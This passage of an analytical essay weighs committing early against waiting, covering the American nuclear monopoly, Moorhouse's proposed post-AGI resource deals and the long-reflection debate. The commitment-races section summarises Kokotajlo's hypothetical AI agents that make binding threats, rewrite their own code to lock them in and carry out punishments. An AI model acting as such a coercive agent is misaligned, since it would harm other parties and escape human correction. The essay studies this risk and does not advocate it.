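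Assadi also takes seriously the objection that early coordination could do more harm than competition. A world government might become a tyranny, and as Caplan points out, it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. The economist Robin Hanson expects institutions without competitors to decay, much as ageing bodies and old software do. Even if it were created early, a world government would have to be nearly permanent to work. If it broke up after a million years, competition would still shape most of the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Any mistake in its design would therefore be nearly permanent too.

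People also disagree about how bad an evolutionary future would be, and Assadi leaves that question open. Competition produced much of what people value today. He suspects the problem may be hard to influence, because if competition overrides human choices, it may also override a choice to address this problem.

The urgency of committing early depends on how fast competition changes values compared with how fast people learn. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and at that speed people could study the problem for centuries before committing to anything. Digital minds that copy themselves in minutes could evolve much faster. The case for coordinating early is strongest if such minds arrive soon and nobody controls how they multiply.

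### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials had been warned that this would not last. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought that America and Britain would stay ahead for three or four years at most, and that only international agreements could keep the world safe after that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

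The American government tried to use the time to reach an agreement. In March 1946, a report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed strict international control of the raw materials for bombs. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added penalties for violators, which no country could veto. According to a history published by Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, this made the plan totally unacceptable to the Soviets. Their delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed a ban on making, owning or using atomic weapons.

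The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

A softer plan might have failed too. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), by the historian David Holloway, draws on Soviet records. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But Holloway doesn't conclude that Stalin wanted an agreement, because a reasonable-sounding alternative also helped to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain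 that Stalin would not have given up his bomb.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the monopoly more forcefully. In December 1947 he proposed an alliance that would tell the Soviet Union to accept international control or face war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, shows that in public Russell generally expected the Soviets to give in. Perkins thinks this makes Russell's position less objectionable than the call for immediate war that some critics accused him of making. The distinction is fair, but such a threat still requires a willingness to fight, as Russell admitted in 1959 when he said that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

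By May 1948 he had become more pessimistic. In a private letter (*BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*), Russell (1948) wrote that he did not expect the Soviets to yield without war, and that he thought a war would be worth while even if western Europe were "lost to civilization for centuries". But he also gave a reason to delay, because military strategists had told him that in a few years the West would be stronger and the Soviet Union would still have no bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than 16 months later, so anyone who followed this advice would have waited too long.

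Missing the chance to act before the Soviets had the bomb turned out far better than Russell expected. In November 1948 he described three possibilities if Soviet policy did not change: war before the Soviets had the bomb, a much worse war afterwards, or submission. Perkins points out that Russell had underestimated a fourth, peaceful coexistence, which he later supported. Russell had come close to this idea in 1945, when he suggested an alliance under American protection that resembled the later NATO.

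The omission had a large effect on the decision. Suppose a war in 1948 would have caused 30 units of harm and a later nuclear war 100. If the later war is certain, fighting early is better. If the later war has only a 20% chance of happening, waiting causes 20 units of harm on average and is the better choice. Nobody knew the real chance. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war, but they came close during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so the outcome doesn't prove that the risk was low.

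The atomic monopoly also gave the United States less power over the Soviet Union than it seemed to. The strategists told Russell that neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. The United States could offer an agreement, which Stalin could refuse, or start a war that might destroy the countries it wanted to protect. It therefore had no easy way to make a good arrangement permanent during its short lead.

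People continued to make the same argument after the monopoly had ended. In 1950, TIME's *Background For War* set out the case for and against preventive war, and one point in favour was that American superiority would never be greater. This is true at any point while a lead is shrinking, so the argument can make acting today seem better than acting tomorrow, but it can't show that acting today is better than not acting at all.

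### Commitment races

If one party has reason to commit early, its rival usually does too. In the treaty example, a party that puts the rival's chance of acting at 10% should wait. If a rumour raises this estimate to 15%, the party should commit at once, and a rival that hears of this has reason to move sooner. Both may act on today's poor information although neither wanted to, and each will then take the other's haste as proof that its fears were justified.

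Daniel Kokotajlo describes a general form of this problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window, in full view of the other, wins because she can no longer swerve and he still can. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

Suppose that in a game of chicken, winning is worth 1 to each driver, losing −1, a crash −10, and both swerving 0. If a driver throws out her steering wheel, and p is the chance that the other driver throws out his at the same moment, her expected payoff is (1 − p) − 10p. If she keeps it, her expected payoff is −p. She should throw it out only if p is below 10%.

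A rival who is likely to commit is a reason to hold back in Chicken but was a reason to hurry in the treaty example, because signing the treaty stops the rival, while throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it and can still react. A government that wants to pre-empt a rival needs to know which situation it is in. If the rival may already have committed in secret, hurrying could cause the crash it was meant to prevent.

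Kokotajlo focuses mainly on AI systems that choose actions only for their consequences. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten others when they expect to benefit and give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse for them. Such an agent wants to commit before others learn about it, so that they will adapt to its commitments, but it knows less if it commits early. Agents would do better as a group if they all thought for longer first, yet each has a reason to stop thinking and commit.

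Even commitments that aren't aggressive can end badly. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve to punish bullies but use different standards of fairness from bargaining theory. Suppose they have 100 units of energy to share, and the second can use at most 50. The *Nash solution* maximises the product of the two shares and gives each of them 50. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives each the same fraction of the most it could have received, or about 67 for the first and 33 for the second.

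If the first AGI has committed to one standard and the second to the other, their demands total about 117 units. Each considers its own demand fair and the other's an attempt at bullying, so each carries out its punishment. If they had met before committing, both would have accepted either division rather than fight.

One objection is that an intelligent system would see this coming and commit to something more sensible. Kokotajlo replies that the advantage goes to whoever commits early, so the system would have to commit before it had worked out what was sensible. Others point out that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answers that people are bad at making commitments they can't escape, whereas an AI might rewrite its own code. An AI may also find it easier to prove that it has done so, and its victims may find it harder to retaliate.

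Another objection is that an agent that falls for this argument would fall for many other appeals to act before it is too late, and would be too foolish to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes so but doesn't want to rely on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem. Assadi gives one reason for doubt. If future AI systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier for them to read or change than our brains are for us, which would make binding commitments much harder to make and prove.

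Where commitments are possible, the agents can also choose less rigid ones. In the energy example, the second AGI could refuse the larger demand only some of the time. If it accepts with a probability of 74%, the first expects about 49 units from demanding 67, slightly less than the 50 it would get by agreeing to an equal split. The first therefore gains nothing by demanding more, and an honest disagreement about fairness leads to conflict 26% of the time instead of always. The policy still wastes a lot, and it works only if both sides understand it before they make their demands.

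Rivals who each fear that the other will rush can also try to remove the reason for rushing. In the treaty example, a party that thinks there is a 15% chance of being pre-empted values waiting at 38.4 and should sign now. If inspections lowered that chance to 10%, waiting would be worth 43.6 and the party should wait. The rival also gains, because it no longer has to fear that the party will rush to commit. A party that wants time to think therefore has a reason to let its rival check that it isn't secretly preparing to act.

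## Agreements that can be made only before the outcome is known

Apart from fear of a rival, one reason to commit early is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning as long as the house is undamaged. After lightning strikes, no insurer would cover the damage for less than the cost of the repairs.

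Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a simple example of the gain from agreeing before the outcome is known. One of two people will end up with 100 and the other with 25, and each is equally likely to get the 100. Each person's utility is the square root of what they have, so the gamble gives each an expected utility of (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5, the same as having 56.25 for certain. If they agree in advance to share equally, each gets 62.5 for certain. Once they know who has the 100, that person would lose 37.5 by sharing and get nothing in return.

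The parties in the treaty example could never lose from free information, because they all wanted the same thing and could ignore what they learned. Here the news gives the two people opposing interests. Economists call the resulting loss the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) cites a survey of people whose relatives had a hereditary cancer linked to the BRCA1 gene. Of those interviewed, 57% declined a free test for the mutation, and one reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance.

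News does harm only if it arrives before people have agreed to insure each other, and even then it doesn't always. In Hatchondo's model, richer people ought to insure poorer ones by buying their risky shares. But people who have just become poorer tend to assume that many others have too. If the share price has held up anyway, they take this as a sign of good prospects and keep shares they would do better to sell. Better information corrects the mistake and can lead to more insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* adds that public news helps people protect themselves directly, as when a farmer who expects a drought plants a different crop. Whether people should want the news early depends on whether insurance or direct protection does them more good.

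### Rules for a game nobody has played yet

The same reasoning applies to constitutions. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, imagine a town in which any resident can order street repairs at public expense. Someone whose own street is full of holes might like this rule. Someone who doesn't know whose street will need work next will expect to pay for many repairs that aren't worth their cost, and will want other residents to have to agree first. But if too many have to agree, bargaining takes too long, because each can hold out for a better deal. A sensible resident will therefore set the number who must agree at the level that minimizes the combined cost of bad decisions and long negotiations.

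Two residents who would fight over a particular street can agree on this number because neither knows who will be on the winning side in later votes. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players discussing the rules before a game. Their situation is usually called the *veil of uncertainty*. It requires less ignorance than the "veil of ignorance" of the philosopher John Rawls, whose imaginary citizens choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. Real negotiators know who they are and only have to be unsure how a rule will affect them.

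Sometimes people already know which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock say that their theory has little relevance to a society divided into fixed classes or ethnic groups where one group is clearly dominant. That group would have no economic reason to give the others an equal say. The theory applies only if people move between groups enough that those in the majority can imagine later being in the minority.

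### Delaying the effective date

In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, Vermeule (2001) looked for rules that put working politicians behind a similar veil. One method is to make them legislate in advance. If Congress sets the rules for presidential succession before a president has died, its members can't tell which party will benefit. Another is to let them decide at any time but delay when the decision takes effect.

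Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the American constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election of representatives. Members who expected to lose their seats would otherwise be especially keen to vote themselves an immediate rise. Under the rule, the rise would probably go to their successors, who may be their political rivals. The Emoluments Clause similarly bars members from taking a federal office during the term in which Congress created it or raised its pay. A president can still promise a member such a job in return for a vote, but the promise is worth less if an election comes first.

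Delaying when a law takes effect can lead a governing party to choose a fairer one. Suppose the party can pass one of two laws, either of which would expire 20 years from now. The biased law would bring the party 10 a year for the first five years. After that, the party would be equally likely to gain or lose 10 a year, since nobody can predict politics so far ahead. The fair law would bring it 2 a year throughout. The party would choose the biased law, worth 50 on average, over the fair one, worth 40. If neither law could take effect for the first five years, the party would instead choose the fair law, worth 30, over the biased one, worth nothing on average.

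Making laws last longer is a less reliable way to get the same result, because politicians care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the first five years of the biased law are worth about 38 to the party today, while the fair law would be worth only 20 even if it lasted forever. Vermeule adds that decision-makers can escape the long-term consequences by deciding as narrowly as possible. In *Bush v. Gore*, for example, which settled the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court limited its reasoning to the circumstances of that case.

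Delaying when a decision takes effect keeps people uncertain about their own interests as they make it, but postponing the decision itself gives them time to find out what those interests are. The US Constitution, for example, prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. When Congress passed a ban in 1807, its members knew who would gain and who would lose.

Delayed laws also have a drawback, because legislators know less about the conditions in which the laws will apply. Vermeule thinks a ten-year delay for all legislation could be disastrous, since the laws in force would always have been written by ill-informed legislators a decade earlier. He also expects politicians with nothing to gain personally to do less, which may be welcome in a legislature that is too active, but not in an emergency.

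The method relies on people's positions changing before the rule takes effect. A government that is certain to dominate the world in twenty years knows who would gain from a law that starts then. If AI gave one country a permanent lead, no delay in the effective date would make that country uncertain again, so any agreement that depends on uncertainty would have to be made before the country gained its lead.

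### Dividing the future before anyone has won it

In March 2026, Forethought published a paper, evidently by its researcher Fin Moorhouse, on agreements that can be made only before the outcome is known. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) is the post announcing it. Moorhouse replies to the common view that people should lock in as little as possible until they have had time to learn and reflect. He thinks this view overlooks three kinds of deal, which concern the shares that different parties will get, the size of the total, and the answers to moral questions.

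Moorhouse's main example is a deal between the United States and China over how to share resources. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Moorhouse assumes that both countries have logarithmic utility, so a tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them whether it is from 1 to 10 units or from 1,000 to 10,000. If 1 unit has a utility of 0 and each tenfold increase adds 1, then 10,000 units have a utility of 4. The gamble therefore has an average utility of 2, which makes it worth as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units.

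Each country should therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units instead of racing. By agreeing on an even split, each could have 5,000.

A country with probability p of winning values racing at 10<sup>4p</sup> units. It will accept an even split, which gives it 5,000 units, if p is no more than about 92%. The same limit applies to its rival, so both will accept an even split only if each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Outside that range they can still agree on an unequal division. A country with a 99% chance would want at least 9,120 units, and its rival would settle for little more than 1.

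These results depend heavily on how much the countries dislike risk. If both considered 10,000 units of resources twice as good as 5,000, racing at even odds would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, and they would gain nothing by sharing. If they valued resources by the square root, racing at even odds would be worth about 2,550 units to each, and both would prefer an even split only if each had between about a 30% and 70% chance of winning. If only one were risk-averse, a deal would still be possible but would probably favour the other, which would want a little over half.

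Logarithmic utility seems plausible for a government that mainly wants its citizens to be safe and rich, since a small part of such enormous resources would be enough, but it poorly describes a government that wants to spread its ideology as far as possible. Moorhouse assumes that both sides have the first kind of government, and negotiators would need to find out whether they do.

However, two such governments could still agree to a deal even if both were very overconfident. Moorhouse assumes that both sides agree on the odds. But if each believed it had a 90% chance of winning, racing would be worth 3,981 units to each, and both would still prefer the 5,000 from an even split. With square-root utility, both would reject an even split once each thought its chance of winning was above about 70%.

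### How much the parties lose by waiting

Moorhouse argues that both sides should want to sign as early as possible. He measures the benefit of a deal by its surplus, the part of the 10,000 units left over after each side gets the least it would accept. The surplus is largest at even odds. News about the race may move the odds either way, but a move towards even odds increases the surplus by less than an equal move away reduces it. The expected surplus therefore shrinks over time, even if one country is already ahead.

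The leader may still prefer to wait. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance, news next year will change this to either 60% or 100% with equal odds, and the two countries would divide any surplus equally. Signing now would give the United States 5,789 units, but it values waiting as much as a guaranteed 7,145. Waiting is worth only about 70 units to China, so China could offer the United States 7,500 to sign today and keep 2,500, which would leave both better off than if they waited.

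The next table starts from even odds and shows what happens if the countries sign only after one of them has pulled ahead. The last column gives the value of such a deal to a country that doesn't yet know whether it will be the leader, again assuming they split the surplus equally.

| Leader's chance when they sign | Least the leader accepts | Least the other accepts | Surplus | Value of the deal in advance |
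|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | 4,937 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 4,587 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 3,880 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 2,052 |

The surplus overstates the loss from waiting. When one country has a 90% chance, the surplus has fallen by 39%, but only because the leader can now insist on more. The countries still have all 10,000 units to divide. For a country that doesn't know whether it will lead, the loss from signing at that stage instead of at the start is only 8%. The loss is 59% if the countries wait until one side has a 99% chance, and 98% if they never reach a deal.

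A short delay may well be worthwhile while the outcome of the race is still uncertain, if the countries can use the time to write better terms. The danger is that they will not notice when this changes. If AI is improving AI, the race could go from even odds to near certainty quickly, and a leader that expects to win soon may stop negotiating.

### Deals over the size of the total and over moral questions

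The second kind of deal can work even when no one wins or loses a race. Suppose Annie and Bob will each own 100 units if people can one day buy stars or sunlight, and 10 units if they can't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie cares only about the average, while Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units in the rich future, and she agrees to pay him 8 in the poor one. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's falls to 44, but he would have 18 units instead of 10 in the poor future, so he now values his prospects as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6.

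People with the same attitude to risk can make such a deal if they want resources for different purposes. A charity concerned about AI might buy options on AI companies. These options pay most when AI advances fastest, which is also when the charity expects its money to be most useful.

In the third kind of deal, people bet on the answer to a moral question. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that totalism is right, meaning roughly that the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing. If it is right, she thinks each unit of resources will do 100 times as much good. Ben has no strong view. Without a deal, each will have 50 units whether or not totalism is right. Ben promises Ava all his units if totalism is right, in return for 6 of hers if it isn't. The deal raises the number of units Ben can expect on average from 50 to 50.4, and Ava expects her units to do nearly twice as much good,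 about 1,040 instead of 545.

With only one partner, Ava can't do much better than this, because Ben has only 50 units to give. In a large market with few people like her, she could stake everything on totalism and multiply her expected impact by about 9. The multiple could not exceed 10 even if the stakes were a trillion times higher under totalism, because nobody will give her better than ten-to-one odds on something with a 10% chance.

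The bet needs a judge, and moral philosophers rarely settle moral questions. Moorhouse suggests that Ava and Ben agree in advance on an AI model, the wording of the question and the date for asking it. They could first test the model for rigour and openness, and cancel the bet if it reached no conclusion. He concedes that they would have to negotiate over the choice of model and question. That may be hard, since a model's answer to a contested moral question could depend on how its developers trained it, in which case Ava and Ben would partly be betting on the developers' choices.

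Private deals also face a legal problem. If governments auction the new resources, as they have auctioned radio spectrum, people can stake money they already have and the winner can bid with it. If governments instead give every citizen a share, most future wealth will arrive as a windfall, and today's savings will be too small to matter. People would have to pledge income from a handout that may never happen, and Moorhouse thinks common-law courts would not currently enforce such a pledge. If nobody can trade the resources at all, people could still trade political support, though most democracies ban the sale of votes.

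### Holding the winner to the deal

A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's newsletter summary of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken their earlier promises. Moorhouse makes the same point about great powers. No court has authority over them, and a country about to dominate the world needn't worry about sanctions or its reputation.

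The risk aversion that makes a country want the deal also gives it some reason to keep it. A country with logarithmic utility and a guaranteed 5,000 units could try to seize all 10,000, but it might be left with 1 if it failed. By the same arithmetic as before, it should try only if its chance of success is above about 92%, or about 70% with square-root utility. An agreement therefore has to keep each side's chance of success well below those levels for as long as it lasts.

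One way to do this is balanced growth, in which both countries expand in proportion and each retaliates against small violations by the other. Moorhouse says this can work if each can see what the other has, if no single act of cheating can be decisive, and if both care enough about the future. Earlier arms-control treaties relied on similar conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspections to check each other's nuclear arsenals, and limited their missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable. The arrangement would fail if one country could build a decisive technology in secret.

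AI might make stronger guarantees possible. Each country could authorize AI systems to punish its own violations, or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled force that enforces the treaty against both. Like the AI-enforced constitution that MacAskill describes, these ideas require giving an AI lasting goals, which is an unsolved problem. The agreement also has to be made early, while the outcome is still uncertain, but early in an intelligence explosion nobody will have tested the systems for enforcing it. Moorhouse is "more hopeful than not" that some combination would work, though he admits that it may seem too strange to the people in charge.

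Countries could limit the damage from a mistake by agreeing for a fixed term, but each would then have reason to race for a stronger position before the next negotiation.

In a comment on finm's announcement, OscarD doubted that two permanent camps would be safe even if the deal held, because they might threaten each other or waste resources competing in space. He would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together, with some influence reserved for each. The two countries might even agree only on how it should reflect on morality, since each presumably believes that honest reflection would favour its own system. A joint system would also solve the enforcement problem, but it would make everything depend on a single design. Moorhouse wants a division partly because a world with several value systems is less likely to be wrong about everything.

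Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries could cooperate that well, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus that people know how to do so safely. A treaty about who gets what does not directly make the technology safer. But it might reduce the pressure to race, because a country that will get half of everything regardless of who finishes first has less reason to neglect safety.

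Moorhouse's general argument for early deals is that everyone involved expects to gain and nobody else is hurt. But his main example, in which two governments divide the future between themselves, leaves out all other countries. Those countries might be no worse off than if one power took everything, but if they had a chance of getting something without the deal, the two governments would be taking that chance from them.

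### Signing away too much

People may agree to a deal they would have refused if they had thought about it properly. This is different from losing a fair bet. A homeowner whose house never burns down gets no payout, but she was still right to buy insurance. Moorhouse worries about someone who sells her claim to future resources because she can't imagine what she would do with them, and who later thinks of many uses for them. If AI does most of the work by then, she may have no way to earn back what she gave up.

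His historical example is privatisation in Russia. According to Forethought's paper, the government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of national wealth in the 1990s. Most people, who were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely wealthy.

The insiders had a much better idea than the sellers of what the vouchers were worth, and they could afford to wait. The example is therefore a better argument against letting poor people sell claims on the future than against a treaty between two governments that are equally unsure who will win. Still, governments can make the same kind of mistake if their leaders rely on advice from AI systems they don't understand.

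Moorhouse discusses several guardrails, mainly for deals between individuals:

- **Tests of understanding.** Only people who can show that they understand a deal could enter it. Somebody would have to decide what counts as understanding, which is already contentious for decisions such as organ donation.
- **Caps on stakes.** Nobody could pledge more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.
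- **Voiding rules.** A court, or an AI model that both parties accept, could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what people knew at the time.
- **Limits on use.** The winner of a bet could own the resources but not use them to build weapons, for example.

A cap is the easiest of these to enforce, but it prevents much of the benefit. If Annie and Bob could each pledge only 10% of what they will have, Bob could give at most 10 in the rich future and Annie at most 1 in the poor one. They could still agree that he gives 8 and she gives 1. Annie's average would then rise by 3.5 instead of 11, and Bob's prospects would improve by the equivalent of 0.2 units instead of 3.9. A society that fears another voucher sale may find the cap worthwhile despite this loss.

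Voiding rules could do more good, because they allow large deals and undo only the bad ones. But judges might confuse bad judgment with bad luck, and if everyone who lost a bet could have it cancelled, nobody would make one. A broad voiding clause between great powers would also be dangerous, because the country that came out ahead could use it as an excuse to leave the deal. Moorhouse favours allowing the most promising deals gradually, and he is more confident that some should be legal than he is about which ones.

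Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on finm's post, proposed extending the idea behind the voiding clause. He argued that if people can trust wiser future judges to cancel bad deals, they could also trust them to write good ones, so people could agree now only on the general principles of exchange and leave the rest for later. He also doubted that Moorhouse's three categories cover more than a small part of what is possible, and expected truly wise deals to look quite different.

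His proposal would help with the conflict between signing early and learning first, because the parties are uncertain about two separate things. They need to sign before they know who will win, but they would do better to settle the details after learning what the resources are worth and how to use them well. For example, the United States and China could agree today that neither will end up with less than a third of whatever resources there are, and leave open how to measure that share. But the vaguer the promise, the easier it will be for the winner to claim to have kept it.

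## Postponing humanity's largest choices: the long reflection

Cotton-Barratt wanted to agree on principles now and leave the details to wiser people later. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), propose something similar for humanity's largest choices. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe. It would then enter the *long reflection*, a long period spent working out what is valuable, and only afterwards take steps it can't undo, such as settling other star systems.

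The main reason for a long reflection is that earlier generations felt sure of moral views that now seem terrible. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces an interview in which MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and was ahead of his time on many issues, but still defended slavery. MacAskill thinks people today are probably making mistakes just as bad, and he would like them to discover those mistakes before spreading them across the galaxy.

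On an impersonal view, a long delay also loses little. MacAskill has suggested 10,000 years in one interview and a million in another, and he compares the delay to the time a person should spend thinking before choosing a career. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, 10,000 years is the same share of its future as seven hours of an 80-year life, and a million years is the same share as a month.

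### What would wait, and for how long

In the comments on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord explained that only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence and the spread of humanity through the galaxy, would have to wait. People could go on inventing other things, and could even adopt a radical technology during the reflection if they had worked out how to make it safe enough and decided that it was worth having. Ord thinks the process should ideally take thousands of years, and at most millions, because after that humanity would start to lose an appreciable share of its future.

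Ord envisions the reflection taking place before anyone builds superintelligence. He sees no need to risk building it first, since people could develop narrower, safer tools to help them think, such as theorem provers. He believes MacAskill meant the same. But in the interviews MacAskill imagined AI systems running the economy, and by 2026 he thought superintelligence might do so much thinking that the reflection could be short in calendar time. Ord's version requires humanity to go without superintelligence for millennia, while MacAskill's requires people to build it safely and then hold back from using it for certain purposes, perhaps for only a few years.

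During the reflection, MacAskill wants people to commit only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge, more empathy and better cooperation. AI systems could supply arguments, or even new kinds of moral experience, but people would make the judgments, at least for a long time. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. In *What We Owe the Future*, he also recommends a variety of societies with fairly free migration between them, because where people choose to move is some evidence of which societies are better.

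If people never agree, they could compromise, for example by letting part of civilisation pursue art and ordinary flourishing while another part pursues pure bliss. MacAskill has also considered dividing the universe equally at the start, which he guesses might give each of ten billion people a thousand galaxies to keep or trade. He isn't sure this would be the best process, because if there is a correct moral view, many owners might fail to find it.

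### Whether later people would use the option

Waiting is useful only if the people who decide later know more and act on what they know. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, and much of the debate about it concerns a related argument for preventing human extinction. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives, its descendants can study whether settling space would do more good than harm, and hold back if it wouldn't. Preventing extinction therefore seems worthwhile even to someone who suspects that the future will be bad.

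*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the people in charge of a very bad future would be unlikely to stop it. They might be cruel or indifferent, or they might have lost control to AI systems with other goals. If they were thoughtful and willing to change course, the future would probably not have become so bad. The post collects earlier versions of this objection, including one by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz and another by Lukas Gloor.

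The option to stop a bad future is worth much less if people are unlikely to use it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the future will be worth 100 and a 30% chance that it will be worth −100. If nobody can stop a bad future, the expected value is 70 − 30 = 40. If people would always stop it, leaving 0, the expected value is 70, which is 30 more. If they would stop it in only one case out of ten, the expected value is 70 − 27 = 43, which is only 3 more.

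Suppose also that in every good future, the people in charge would have been willing to stop if things had gone badly. The chance that humanity ends up with such people is then 73%. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because nearly all of that chance comes from futures in which there is nothing to stop. In the treaty example, by contrast, the parties were just as likely to ignore bad news as good.

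Gloor accepts that option value matters somewhat. There might still be harm to prevent after a careful reflection, and descendants will know facts about the world that could change which risks seem worst. He thinks option value is highly relevant for someone who gives reasonable weight to moral views on which achieving very good futures matters most, but he objects to using it to make preventing extinction a top priority for someone who gives those views very little weight.

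One of the post's readers pointed out that survival also keeps bad options open, including losing control. Another doubted that reflection would help even if it happened, because many people hold values he finds horrifying, such as a belief in harsh retribution, and might keep them after long reflection. He compared this to an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and first reflects at length on whether they should be green or blue. A third reader complained that the title was too broad, since the post criticises option value only as a reason to prevent extinction.

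The third reader is right, but the objection does less damage to the long reflection than to the argument about extinction. A society reflecting in the way Ord describes might use its options, but people can't assume they will become such a society. In the example, cutting the chance of a bad future from 30% to 25% today would raise the expected value from 43 to 52.5, a gain about three times the whole value of being able to stop later. Some protection against the worst outcomes therefore can't wait for the reflection, because it has to work even if the reflection never happens.

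### Errors that time may not fix

Wei Dai (2026) thinks the name "long reflection" wrongly suggests that people have simply lacked the time to think. He lists eight human flaws that he expects to be hard to fix even with help from AI. He argues that people have no workable moral theory and are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy without realising it. They use morality to compete for status, which often discourages careful thought. Flattery and plausible arguments can easily mislead them, and they don't understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to get better at it.

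If Dai is right, having more people think for more centuries could leave the most important errors in place. Averaging a hundred people's estimates removes about nine-tenths of their independent errors but none of the error they share. Dai therefore prefers the name "long self-correction", for a process that changes people and may fail.

A commenter on his essay added that the result might depend on the order in which people learn things, since each idea changes how they see the next. Two nearly identical processes could then end in bitter disagreement. The commenter's example is a high-school student who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for ten years, and discovers in her first month of work that she hates it. She can still change careers, but people who rebuilt the universe to suit a mistaken theory might not get another chance. The commenter would therefore rather people moved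 forward in small steps and never pursued any one value to the extreme.

Ord was sympathetic to nearly all of this, and saw the self-correction as part of the long reflection rather than an alternative to it. Both men base their hopes on the moral progress people have made over thousands of years. Ord points out that they made it without any formal structure, and often with only a few scattered thinkers free to work on it. He would therefore avoid designing a formal process, which might itself get stuck.

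This evidence is hard to interpret because nobody knows what caused the progress, which Dai himself calls mysterious. Another commenter suspects that technology made it easier to be decent, since a rich person today can get from machines and paid workers what a nobleman once got from forced labour. On that account, the treatment of farm animals shows how little people have changed when being good still requires sacrifice. If so, a few thousand more years of discussion might achieve much less than the last few thousand did.

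Ord and Dai disagree about the order of the stages. Ord wants humanity to deal with the immediate dangers before it starts to reflect. Dai believes that humanity will be safe only when most of the correction is finished, because flawed people could settle on a wrong answer or end the process out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them. If Dai is right, delay during the reflection would be much more harmful than MacAskill's comparison suggests, because people would be running a risk for as long as the reflection lasted. A 0.01% chance each year of going permanently wrong adds up to a 63% chance over 10,000 years.

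There may also be no single answer. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values can be good in themselves and still be incompatible. No city could have combined the virtues of Athens, which offered its citizens broad political participation, with those of Sparta, which had kings and compulsory military service. Stocker concludes that the reflection would be pointless without one best way to live. That goes too far, because people would still gain by learning which values conflict and what each compromise would sacrifice. But without a single answer, it would be harder to say when they had finished.

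### Whether the world could wait that long

Robin Hanson objects that nobody can postpone irreversible choices for centuries without stopping ordinary life. Many small, local decisions push in the same direction and within a few decades add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to undo. Nobody decided to rebuild the world's cities around cars, for example, but few countries could now afford to reverse the change. A world government would need far more control over people to prevent such changes than to prevent nuclear war or pandemics.

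Ord calls this a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill has proposed to ban all new technology. His reply is fair, but two problems remain. If ordinary change continues for thousands of years, it will settle many large questions by accident, and value drift will change the people doing the reflecting. Even a narrow ban on superintelligence and interstellar settlement has to stop everyone, everywhere, for as long as it lasts. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody gets around it, the ban has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000. For a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly chance would have to fall to about one in 95,000.

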